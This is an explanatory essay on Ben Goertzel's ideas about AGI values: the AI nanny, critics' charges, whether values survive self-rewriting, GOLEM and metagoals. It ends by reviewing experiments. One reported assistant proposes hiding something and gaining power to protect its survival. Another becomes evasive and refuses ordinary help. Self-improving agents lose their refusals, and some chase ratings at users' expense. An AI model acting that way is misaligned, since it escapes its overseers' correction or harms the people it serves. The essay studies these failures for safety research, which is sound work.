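His case for building it had five premises. People cannot practically halt technological progress. As technology advances, smaller groups can do more damage, and people become less able to monitor the danger. A nanny would be much easier to build than an AI that would very probably bring about a good Singularity. Finally, a permanent ban on new technology would be undesirable. He called this last premise a value judgement and thought the other four likely but uncertain.

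Goertzel described himself as a rebel who hated bosses, but he compared the nanny to government, which he saw as unpleasant but made necessary by human nature. He conceded that installing one would require either unusual cooperation between the most powerful governments or a single party acting without everyone else's permission. The second route is hard to reconcile with his 2004 objection to launching a Transcension against most people's will, because the nanny, though it would delay a Transcension, would still rule people who had never agreed to it.

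According to LessWrong's *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon suggested that programming a safe nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of Friendly AI. Their case is strong where the goals are concerned. To avoid actions that a strong majority would oppose if they knew about them, the nanny would have to predict people's informed opinions, and a mistake could last for two centuries. Such prediction is a large part of what Yudkowsky wanted his AI to do.

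Goertzel thought critics underestimated a different problem, the difficulty of keeping a superintelligence's goals intact while it repeatedly rewrites itself. He considered this much harder than building a nanny, which avoids the problem because it would barely rewrite itself. But he admitted that goals could be misunderstood in the nanny too, since it might misinterpret its instruction to listen to corrections. He argued only that it could be better than the alternatives.

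Even in this protective arrangement, people would be far behind the AI. Asked how the nanny would notice somebody building a rival smarter than itself, Goertzel told readers to picture a kind, highly intelligent person supervising the creative projects of a room full of chimps. The chimps would probably be safe, but they would no longer decide anything important about the future.

The nanny would not settle whether humans would be left behind, since after 200 years it would hand control to something more intelligent. Goertzel cheerfully admitted that he did not know what would happen then. He wanted there to be several copies of himself, some remaining much as he was and others gradually merging with vastly more powerful minds. He wanted the same for anyone who wished it, and for people to be able to stay "legacy humans" if they preferred.

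Goertzel brought the idea to an academic journal in 2012 with *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, one of the replies to the philosopher David Chalmers in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* issue on the Singularity. Chalmers had suggested that if no Singularity happens in the next few centuries, the most likely reason will be that people or human-level AIs gave up trying to bring one about. Goertzel offered the AI nanny as a plausible way for this to happen. He also considered a nanny that would prevent the Singularity forever, although a year earlier he had rejected permanently restraining technology.

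### From the universe to human beings

By 2012 the values had become narrower. *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, which Goertzel wrote with Joel Pitt, refers to human joy and growth. The change matters for human survival because an AI that replaced people with happier and more inventive minds would have raised the totals that the 2004 principle measures, but destroyed everything it was supposed to promote under the 2012 wording.

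The protection now depends on what "human" means, and Goertzel and Pitt used the word loosely. They considered whether people should fuse with AGI before its intelligence is too far beyond ours. Some would regard this as giving up their humanity, but Goertzel and Pitt replied that the concept of humanity is not fixed. People of the distant past might hardly recognize us as the same species, since we carry mobile phones and cannot hunt, and few of us mourn the person we were ten years ago.

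That is a fair point about gradual change, but people who lived through the last ten years chose much of what happened to them and kept most of their memories and attachments. A being descended from humans through a thousand redesigns might have done neither. If it still counted as human, an AI could promote "human" joy in a world that nobody alive today would think contained any people.

Goertzel and Pitt doubted that Friendly AI could be guaranteed, and aimed to make a good outcome significantly more likely than not. Their nine suggestions include keeping the early stages of self-improvement fairly slow, with plenty of human involvement, and developing advanced AGI "sooner not later", so that people who care about ethics are ahead of those who do not.

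They also argued against government bans. Once AGI looked clearly possible, some countries would press ahead while others negotiated, and a nation could hide its research far more easily than a nuclear test. They distrusted "self-appointed elite groups" that claim to know what is best for everyone. Yet only five months earlier, Goertzel had been prepared to consider a nanny that one party would impose on the whole world. If these objections are right, the nanny would have to detect forbidden AI research that governments could not, and the elite that programmed it would be untrustworthy too.

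### The critics' case

Critics who find cosmism sinister may object to its ancestry as well as its plans. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres grouped it with six other overlapping movements, whose names together form the acronym: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, Rationalism, Effective Altruism and longtermism. According to DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded, they argued that the values behind much of the drive to build AGI come from twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. They also argued that the eugenicists' racism, ableism and other prejudices remain widespread in the movement to build AGI, which harms marginalised groups and centralises power while using the language of "safety" and "benefiting humanity".

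In its summary of the paper, the Montreal AI Ethics Institute lists some of the evidence: early eugenicists developed transhumanism, the movements share many members, and, like a religion, they have an account of the last days. Torres adds in *TESCREAL* that the movement has roots in nineteenth-century Russian cosmism and has become enormously influential in Silicon Valley since about 2015.

Descent from eugenics does not by itself make an idea wrong, but the criticism is uncomfortable when applied to Goertzel's own words. Joyous Growth alone would allow an AI to replace unproductive minds with "better" ones, which would mean ranking lives by quality and removing those ranked lower. Goertzel added choice to prevent this. Coercion was central to what made eugenics monstrous, so the addition answers much of the charge. An opponent can still reply that a right which enough joy and growth can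 outweigh is a poor defence for people whom the powerful already undervalue.

The charge about centralised power fits Goertzel less well, because he has argued for years that no company or government should control AGI. The single bundle also hides deep disagreements, since it groups Goertzel, who wants to build AGI, with Yudkowsky, who wants everyone to stop building it. RU Sirius, a writer long associated with transhumanism, had a similar doubt when he interviewed Torres, and mainly wanted to find out whether many people believe in the whole bundle.

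*Whose Safety?* (2026) takes the criticism further. Drawing on the theorist Sylvia Wynter, it argues that these movements' idea of the humanity they hope to save excludes Black and other marginalised people. A similar exclusion could occur in the informed public discussion that Goertzel hopes would settle the choice of values. The people best placed to follow it would have time, education and access to its organisers, and the resulting majority might include few of those who have most to lose.

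*Whose Safety?* also argues that fear of an apocalypse drives members of the bundle to build AGI first, rather than stopping them from building it. Goertzel's five-step plan followed the same reasoning in 2004, when he wanted fast research because humans might otherwise develop other dangerous technologies before AGI.

### Could successors rightly take our place?

Goertzel's friend Hugo de Garis, whose cosmism is more extreme than Goertzel's own, gives the most direct defence of human replacement. As Goertzel explains it, de Garis contrasts "Terrans", who consider humanity's continued existence all-important, with "Cosmists". A Cosmist would ask why anyone should regret our disappearance if our AI successors were more intelligent, more creative, and perhaps more conscious, ethical and loving than we are.

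One answer is that the people who disappeared would have lost their lives, and their successors' virtues would not make up for that. Loving successors would presumably see this, so it is odd to imagine them replacing unwilling people. Another answer, which Goertzel pointed out, is that replacement by something better is not assured, because things might go wrong and all life and intelligence on Earth might be destroyed. A Cosmist therefore has almost as much reason as a Terran to fear careless AI development.

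De Garis also considered the compromise that most futurists prefer, in which people gradually merge with their machines instead of being replaced by them. He thought this was largely a delusion. By his estimate, physics allows a grain of sand to have many orders of magnitude more computing power than the whole human race, so the human part of a merged mind would soon hardly matter. If he is right, the human part of anyone who merged to keep up would still be left behind. They might still have a good life, but keeping up would be a weak reason to merge for someone who wants to stay in charge of their life.

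Goertzel's preferred future would let people both stay human and merge with a superhuman mind. The writer Calum Chace reports in *Never work with children or animals … or humans* that Goertzel said on a podcast he saw nothing wrong with staying broadly human and free of most pains, or with fusing "with the superhuman god-mind as aggressively as possible". People could switch between these lives or have copies of themselves living several. But Goertzel also thought a superintelligent mind would most likely be indifferent to humans.

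Indifference would be worse for people than Goertzel seems to suggest. Builders who clear a field for a car park kill the beetles in it without hating them. A human community could live beside an indifferent superintelligence only as long as the AI had no use for the land, energy and materials the community needed. The AI would have to care about the people who chose each option to keep all the options open for centuries.

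### What Goertzel said in 2025 and 2026

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Goertzel replied the following month in *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong*. He agreed that nobody can be certain AGI will not cause human extinction, but saw no good argument that it will. As in 2012, he dismissed arguments about randomly chosen minds, saying that people will instead build "mind children" that start with some version of human values and the job of serving at least some humans.

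A reader objected that Goertzel had overstated the book's claim. Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching programme at the University of Texas, quotes the claim as applying to superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current techniques". Goertzel's position is therefore closer to the book's than the exchange suggests, since he does not think that making large language models larger will turn them into AGI, and he is building his own system differently. He does see these models as evidence that machines can learn values, because training changes how they behave.

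As further evidence, he argued that mammals are more intelligent than reptiles and tend to be more compassionate, and that humans extend compassion further still. But humans also keep billions of other animals in cages. Goertzel and Pitt had conceded part of this problem in 2012. Discussing de Garis's view that a superhuman mind would hardly care about people, they noted that questions about animal consciousness rarely lead anyone to change their diet.

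The phrase "mind children" is also only partly reassuring. Another reader welcomed it, writing that giving birth to such minds was "our cosmic destiny and duty". Parents expect their children to outlive them and take over the world, and most are glad of it, but they do not expect to hand it over within a year or two of the birth to a child that may not need them for anything.

Goertzel expects AI to advance about that fast. In *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, a 2026 episode of Liron Shapira's programme *Doom Debates*, Goertzel forecast human-level AGI around 2029 and significantly superhuman AI within six to twelve months after that. Asked for the probability of doom, he said "π percent", because he thought nobody had a rational way to estimate it. He added that the chance of catastrophe without AGI was not small either, given nuclear weapons, future bioweapons and the people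 in charge of them.

He told Shapira that if people design the first AGI well, caring for humans and other sentient beings should be the default among superintelligences. He would make compassion one of the AI's top goals and then raise the AI by working with it on useful projects, much as he had raised his own children. The scope had widened again since 2012, with other sentient beings now counted alongside humans. This generous view brings back the old question of what the AI should do when our interests conflict with those of a much larger number of other minds.

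Goertzel worries most about the period between the first human-level AGI and superintelligence, when people would be using AGIs against one another. He fears a race in which American and Chinese AIs each have to improve themselves faster than the other. In his reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, he describes a more ordinary way people could be left behind, in which automation destroys jobs faster than new ones appear in countries too poor to pay everyone a basic income. He thought the result might be terrorism and fascist crackdowns.

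In 2004 and 2011, Goertzel's remedy for this kind of danger was a steward or nanny that could stop a dangerous project anywhere. By 2026 he no longer expected the political conditions for it. He called a rational, democratic world government that would decide the pace of AGI a pleasant idea for science fiction, and said geopolitics was not moving that way. He now wants many groups around the world to own and run AGI together, so that no small set of leaders can control it. People would have no guardian to stop dangerous projects, but they would also face less risk from one.

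Shapira offered Goertzel an imaginary dial that would halve the time every research group took to reach its breakthroughs. Goertzel said he would speed things up, though he would have preferred a dial that distinguished between developers. He believed that his own team would reach AGI before the big companies and governments, and doubling everybody's pace would not change the order. He also told Shapira that he had tried and failed to convince himself that an AI that started out nasty would become kind, and that the mainstream industry was not building AI in the way he thought necessary. If he is wrong about who is ahead, speeding everyone up would bring the kind of AGI he fears sooner and give people half as long to prepare for it.

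## Would the values survive in an AI that rewrites itself?

Goertzel conjectured that more abstract values are more likely to survive when an AI rewrites itself. An AI might do this many times, so even a small chance of losing a value at each rewrite matters.

Suppose a value has the same chance of surviving each rewrite, independent of the others. If that chance is 99%, the value has about a 37% chance of surviving 100 rewrites (0.99^100). If it is 99.9%, the value has about a 90% chance, so abstract values would need only a slight advantage at each rewrite to end up with a large one. But even at 99.9%, the chance of surviving 1,000 rewrites is only about 37%.

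The odds of losing a value would probably change from one rewrite to the next. Goertzel worried in 2002 that a small mistake would make an AI a poorer judge of its next rewrite, so the odds would worsen over time. Yudkowsky thought that a system that wanted to be Friendly would rewrite itself to be more Friendly, so the odds would improve. Suppose the risk of losing a value starts at 1% and halves with every rewrite. The total risk is then only about 2%, however many rewrites follow. Nearly all the danger would come in the first few rewrites, when people might still understand the AI well enough to correct it. Whether the value was abstract or specific would hardly matter.

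### An AI that wants only paperclips

Two days before Goertzel published his essay, Yudkowsky made an argument on SL4 that counts against the conjecture, though he was answering another member, Keith Henson. Yudkowsky claimed that a paperclip maximizer could learn all it needed for the job without its distant parts coming to want different things, because "the target is constant, only the aim gets updated".

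Henson doubted this. He thought the AI might begin to wonder what paperclips are for. It might switch from metal to plastic, then to report covers because they work better, and finally question whether papers need fastening at all and turn to magnetic media. Yudkowsky asked why any of that would matter to a mind that only wants paperclips. Such an AI has no interest in holding paper together, so it has no reason to care that report covers do it better.

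If Yudkowsky is right, a goal can last without being abstract, since making paperclips is at least as narrow a goal as "Don't kill humans". In his view, the goal lasts because the AI keeps it separate from its knowledge, so learning changes only the knowledge. Yudkowsky guessed that Henson was picturing another kind of system, such as a neural network trained by reinforcement, which does not cleanly separate goals from knowledge. Any change that improves such a system's performance on a task might also change its goal.

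The disagreement therefore depends largely on how people build AI. Today's language models are neural networks, and their makers cannot point to a separate part that holds the goal. Yudkowsky's argument gives little reason to expect narrow goals to survive in such systems, although it does not show that abstract goals would be more likely to survive.

Henson's second objection was about copies of an AI that share a goal but have different information. He imagined two friendly AIs, millions of light years apart, each steering its own galaxy to soften a collision. They might both dodge the same way, like two people who keep stepping into each other's path on a pavement. Yudkowsky suggested that each AI could keep an identical, simple "reference mind" and give it only the information both AIs would have, so that both copies would produce the same plan. This works here because the AIs always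 share a goal and need only agree on how to achieve it.

Even an AI with a perfectly separate goal would have to interpret that goal. The paperclip example hides this difficulty because paperclips are easy to recognise. If programmers gave an AI the rule "Don't kill humans" and it later learned to copy human minds into computers, it would have to decide whether deleting a copy counted as killing. The rule could stay unchanged in its program while the AI's answer determined whether millions of people lived. Joy, growth and choice would need even more interpretation.

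### When a value lasts in name only

Henson's reasoning also shows how an abstract value can survive while things people cared about disappear. Suppose the AI's goal had been to keep documents together, which is the purpose of paperclips. Plastic clips serve that goal, report covers serve it better, and a magnetic disk serves it best. The goal never changes, but by the end there are no paperclips and no paper. That is fine if people only wanted their documents kept together, but not if they were fond of paperclips.

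People are one of many possible ways to produce joy, growth and choice, much as paperclips are one of many ways to keep documents together. Goertzel expected the values to start from human concepts and feelings and to "gain other, related groundings" as the Transcension went on. So part of the reason to expect abstract values to survive is that more outcomes count as survival.

The survival arithmetic applies to meanings too. Suppose an AI recognises a large set of situations as respecting someone's choice, and each rewrite replaces a random 1% of them. After 100 rewrites, only about 37% of the original situations would be left. After each rewrite, the AI could honestly say that it still valued choice and that its idea of choice had barely changed since the last version.

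People would find this kind of change harder to notice than a broken rule. They can count how many humans an AI has killed, but they would have to argue about whether it still meant what they mean by "growth". An AI may lose a specific rule more easily, but people are more likely to notice the loss, which could matter if they still have time to act.

### GOLEM

Goertzel spent years looking for a way to preserve an AI's goals, however abstract or concrete they were. In *On the Preservation of Goals in Self-Modifying AI Systems* (2008), he described "goal drift", in which an AI revises its own code and ends up with different goals as an unintended side effect. He said he had found some new ways to think about the problem but had certainly not solved it.

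Goertzel sketched a design in a March 2010 blog post called *Chinese Parent Theorem*. A Chinese friend had joked that a self-modifying AI needs a traditional Chinese parent to watch it from outside and keep nagging it about its original goals. Goertzel realised that his design already had a part that did this. He called an AI "steadfast" if it keeps pursuing the same goals over a long period, and he treated making an AI steadfast as a separate problem from giving it good goals.

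He developed the idea into GOLEM, which stands for Goal-Oriented LEarning Meta-Architecture. It is a framework that people could put around many kinds of AI, including OpenCog. Its main parts are

- a goal evaluator, the "parent", which scores any possible future by how well it fulfils the goal
- an operating program, which controls what the AI does at present
- a searcher, which looks for better programs
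- a predictor, which estimates how likely a program is to lead to a given future
- a tester, which checks predictors against a stored history of what the AI did and what happened
- a metaprogram, which uses the other parts to choose new programs and divides the computing power among them.

Suppose the searcher finds a new operating program. The predictor estimates that it has a 70% chance of leading to a future that the goal evaluator scores at 10, and a 30% chance of leading to one that it scores at 0. The program's expected score is 7, so the metaprogram installs it if the current program's expected score is 6. A program that made the AI much cleverer but indifferent to its goal would score badly, because it would lead to futures that the evaluator rates low. The AI therefore evaluates every rewrite against its original goal, which includes an instruction to preserve this whole arrangement.

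Goertzel thought that he or someone else could probably prove that such a system would keep its architecture while pursuing its goal. His conjecture assumed that the goal evaluator works correctly and that nobody tampers with the hardware. He got partway through a proof before more practical matters distracted him. Four years later, in *GOLEM*, Goertzel (2014) offered an "informal but careful argument" that the design may preserve an AI's initial goals while it radically improves its intelligence.

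Tim Tyler, who commented on the 2010 post, thought the first thing to prove was that the AI would not "wirehead" itself, or tamper with its own measure of success. Goertzel replied that it could do this only by changing its parent or its basic architecture, so proving that those stay the same would be enough. Given his assumptions, that is a fair answer.

The predictor is a weaker point. The tester can check it only against the past, and a radical rewrite is by definition unlike anything in the past. A predictor that has been very accurate about small changes might still be badly wrong about a program that thinks in a completely new way. The metaprogram, working as designed, would then install that program, and the goal would be lost because of a bad forecast.

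Goertzel thought the hardest part was the goal evaluator. It has to update the details of a goal as the world changes while preserving the goal's "spirit", which he admitted is very subjective. An evaluator built like the rest of the system would need a parent of its own, a "Chinese Grandparent" for the AI. The series of parents has to end somewhere, perhaps with a human, a piece of fixed code or the aggregated wishes of humanity. Goertzel liked the last option, but he pointed out that living with a superhuman AI would change what people wanted, so the goals would evolve in directions nobody could predict.

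This did not bother him much. Another commenter, Bob Mottram, argued that inflexible goals always lead to extinction eventually, and that the only universal goals are extremely vague ones such as "keep surviving". Goertzel tended to agree about the long run, but he thought a steadfast AI might last long enough for people to become gods slowly, over perhaps 1,000 years. In his view, someone who became a god in five seconds would basically be dying "in a flash of ecstasy", while a god who had changed gradually would be more genuinely the same person.

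Mottram's point supports the 2004 conjecture, since he also expected only very general goals to last. GOLEM weakens the conjecture, because the design would preserve any goal that its evaluator could score. "Be nice to humans" would be as safe as joy, growth and choice, and might even be safer, because it is probably easier to score. If GOLEM worked, there would no longer be a reason to choose abstract values for the sake of their survival.

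In *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021), Goertzel distinguished a "fixed GOLEM", in which the goal evaluator, the tester, the metaprogram and the structure of the stored history never change, from an "adaptive GOLEM", in which experience can change everything. The argument for steadfastness is much stronger for the fixed version. But by 2024 he doubted that anyone could keep part of a highly intelligent system unchangeable, as the fixed version requires.

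An adaptive GOLEM could revise the parts meant to protect its goal. Some theorists expect such a system to end up with pathological goals, such as megalomania or total self-centredness. In his 2023 description of Hyperon with colleagues, Goertzel says he sees no rational reason to believe this. He suspects that if such systems tend towards anything, it is more likely to be compassionate and beneficial. He gives this as an intuition, as he did with the attractors of 2004.

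### Goals that settle down

Goertzel's 2024 metagoals were another attempt to let an AI change freely without losing its goals. He based them on theorems about fixed points. A fixed point of a process is something the process leaves unchanged.

One of these, the contraction mapping theorem, concerns processes that bring any two points closer together by at least a fixed proportion. An example is halving a number and adding 5. Starting from 0, repeating this gives 5, 7.5, 8.75 and so on, approaching 10. Starting from 100 gives 55, 32.5, 21.25 and so on, which also approaches 10. According to the theorem, every such process has exactly one fixed point (here, 10), and repeating the process always leads towards it.

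Goertzel applied the theorem to probabilities over the states an AI might be in. Roughly, he wanted the AI to pursue a metagoal that makes each round of self-modification behave like the halving process. The AI's goals would then change less with each round and settle.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that the stable point is close to the starting point. In the example, someone can start at 100 and end at 10. An AI's goals could likewise become perfectly stable a long way from where its makers put them. If the first rewrite moves the goals by one unit and each later change is at most 90% as large as the one before, the total movement could be as much as 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9), or 10 units. To keep the goals close to where they started, the makers would need a small first change and later changes that shrink quickly.

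Goertzel has made a similar concession about AIs that repeatedly improve their own goals. He thought that an AI far along in this process might change its goals very little from one version to the next. But the process would probably begin with goals close to human ones, and he knew of no reason to think those would avoid radical drift.

His other main tool, Schauder's theorem, does not require the process to bring starting points closer together. It guarantees that a fixed point exists under certain conditions but gives no general method for finding one, so Goertzel relied on approximate versions that search for it. He used these for metagoals that let an AI's goals keep changing at a moderate pace. Even at 1% per rewrite, though, the goals could be mostly different after 100 rewrites.

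Goertzel also suggested a mixed approach, with an AI letting its goals evolve gradually when this seemed manageable and holding them steady when too much was uncertain. He only sketched his proofs, but he wanted AI researchers to start testing metagoals in existing systems without waiting for the full theory.

### One general principle against many specific ones

The experiment closest to the test Goertzel wanted compared general and specific values, but it did not involve self-modification. In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023), Kundu, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, asked whether a language model could learn good behaviour from a single broad principle.

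Their method, Constitutional AI, uses written principles in place of most human feedback. One model writes two answers to a question. A second model reads a principle and judges which answer fits it better. A third model, the preference model, learns to score answers from many thousands of these judgements, and its scores guide the training of the final assistant.

Kundu and colleagues focused on five traits that would be worrying in a more powerful AI, including stated desires for power and self-preservation. They wrote four specific principles against each trait. For comparison, they also wrote nine general principles, all expressing roughly the idea that the AI should do what is best for humanity. One of these asks which response someone who "deeply loves humanity" would prefer. In the cleanest comparison, the two preference models learned from the same questions and the same pairs of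 answers, so only the principles differed.

Kundu and colleagues tested the preference models on nine sets of about 1,000 questions each, where one answer was risky and another harmless. The general principles did nearly as well as the specific ones on some traits. They were weakest on an AI's insistence that it has its own identity, where the models chose the harmless answer nearly 60% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. The researchers thought the link between this trait and the good of humanity might be too loose. The general principles also seemed to work only in the largest models, which had 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network).

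The team then used the general principles to train assistants. One of them, which also learned from human judgements of helpfulness, became as helpful as an assistant trained on a longer list of principles against harmful answers, and nearly as harmless. When someone asked what it would do if others wanted to take away something essential to its survival, it answered that its role was to serve humanity, not to ensure its own survival. The assistant trained on the longer list suggested hiding the thing and building up its own power.

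This partly supports Goertzel, because a broad principle covered dangers that nobody had listed. But he had contrasted abstract values with human-centred ones, and "do what's best for humanity" is both. The experiment therefore suggests that an AI can have a general value and still focus on people, which is closer to what Yudkowsky wanted. Kundu and colleagues also found that specific principles gave finer control over particular harms, so they recommended using both general and specific principles.

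A second assistant learned from the general principles without any data on helpfulness. Its training rewarded whatever the preference model judged best for humanity. The assistant improved for about 250 training steps, but with further training it became evasive and people found it less and less helpful. When asked the question about survival, it replied that it was not designed to advise on such matters and that the person should ask a human expert.

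The experiment gives little evidence about whether values last, because the team measured each assistant after training it, and no assistant rewrote itself. The results also concern the models' answers, and an AI that gives modest answers about power might still act differently when it has some. Kundu and colleagues were careful not to claim that the models have desires.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) points out that a model interprets a broad principle like "good for humanity" using the text it learned from. It may therefore favour the views that appear most often in that text, and people may not be able to tell before they release the model. This dependence on human writing partly helps the value survive, because it ties the phrase to what many people have meant by it. An AI that trained its successor mainly on its own output would loosen that tie. Each generation would learn what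 the phrase means from the previous one, and small misunderstandings could accumulate.

Researchers still use specific principles. *C3AI* (2025) used a statistical method and 300 conversations to choose 15 of Anthropic's 58 constitutional principles for training a model. The 15 include broad principles, such as "Humanity First", and four about cultural sensitivity.

### Agents that change themselves

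Simple self-modifying AIs of the kind Goertzel hoped to study now exist, although their makers mostly select them for qualities other than their values. The theoretical ideal is the Gödel machine, which accepts a change to itself only after proving that the change would increase its expected success. Goertzel called it "obviously infeasible" in 2010. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026) describes how practical systems have replaced the proof with tests. For example, the Darwin Gödel Machine modifies its own source code and keeps the descendants that score well on benchmarks. As the paper notes, higher scores do not establish that the new versions are safe or that they improved at anything outside the tests.

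There is evidence that AIs can become less safe as they change themselves. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied four ways that agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks, improve themselves. An agent can retrain its model, add to its memory, make or collect tools, or rearrange the steps it follows.

The first of these is closest to rewriting a mind. In one method, a single model invents coding problems, solves them and learns from the results. Shao and colleagues compared several models before and after this kind of self-training, and all of them became less safe. They also tested two models every ten steps over 200 steps of training and saw a gradual decline in safety. The problems the models invented contained nothing openly harmful. A short period of safety training afterwards raised one model's share of safe answers only from 59.5%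 to 62.75%, still below its level before self-training.

Another agent, which operated a computer, at first refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing websites. After training on tasks chosen to address its recent failures, it carried out the instructions and no longer avoided the websites.

Agents could become less safe even when the model stayed the same. Shao and colleagues had one coding agent do three rounds of work and store the strategies it learned. They let another system try 20 rearrangements of its working steps and kept the version that did best at coding. They then asked both for malicious or risky code. The table shows the share of these requests that each refused. The last column shows the results when the researchers added an instruction either to treat memories as "references" rather than rules, or to pay attention to safety.

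| What the agent changed | Refused at first | Refused after self-improvement | Refused with the added instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its memory | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Its working steps | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

If the first agent lost the same share of its refusals in each of the three rounds, it kept about 82% of them each time, far below the 99% in the earlier arithmetic. At that rate, it would have refused about 13% of the requests after ten rounds. But Shao and colleagues measured only the beginning and the end, so most of the loss may have come from one round, or the loss may have stopped.

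In the new workflow, which looked harmless, the system wrote three answers independently and then combined them. The combining step tended to favour the most detailed answer, which was often the most dangerous one when the request was for malicious software.

A simulated customer-service agent changed more suddenly. Shao and colleagues followed it for 100 rounds, testing it every ten, and it stayed safe until its behaviour collapsed at round 60. Between rounds 50 and 60 it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds lead to high ratings. It lost its good behaviour because of this one experience, not gradually or through a fixed chance of failure in each round.

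Shao and colleagues also gave leading 2025 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, records of past successes in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In more than 60% of cases, the models repeated whatever had worked before, even though it was bad for the person they were dealing with or for the business. Without these records, they never did this. In one case, an agent whose past patients had liked being reassured told someone who had been shot to breathe deeply.

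These last results fit the worry that an AI's values will change in meaning better than the worry that it will lose them. The service agent kept trying to satisfy customers and the medical agent kept trying to comfort patients, so both of these fairly general aims survived. But the agents had learned from experience a superficial version of each aim, and they followed it where it made no sense. An AI that learned from experience what joy looks like could go wrong in the same way.

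The drop in refusals is easier to reconcile with Goertzel's conjecture, because "Don't write malicious code" is a specific rule and the agents followed it less as they improved. But Shao and colleagues did not measure an abstract value alongside it, so the experiment cannot show that one would have lasted longer. The agents were improving at coding, and nothing in the process rewarded them for refusing. Goertzel wanted an AI to select for joy, growth and choice, among other things, when it rewrites itself, and a specific rule might last just as well if the AI selected for it. All the agents also kept the same basic design throughout, so their changes were tiny compared with the ones he had in mind.

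A closer test of the conjecture would combine the two studies. Researchers could train one copy of a model on a broad principle and another on specific rules. Both copies would then train themselves on the same tasks for several hundred steps, with tests every ten. The tests would need to include unfamiliar cases, such as an unreasonable demand for a refund, where a model could keep its principle and still misapply it. A third copy, trained on joy, growth and choice, and a fourth, trained to do what is best for humanity, would help show whether a value lasts because it is abstract or because of its content.
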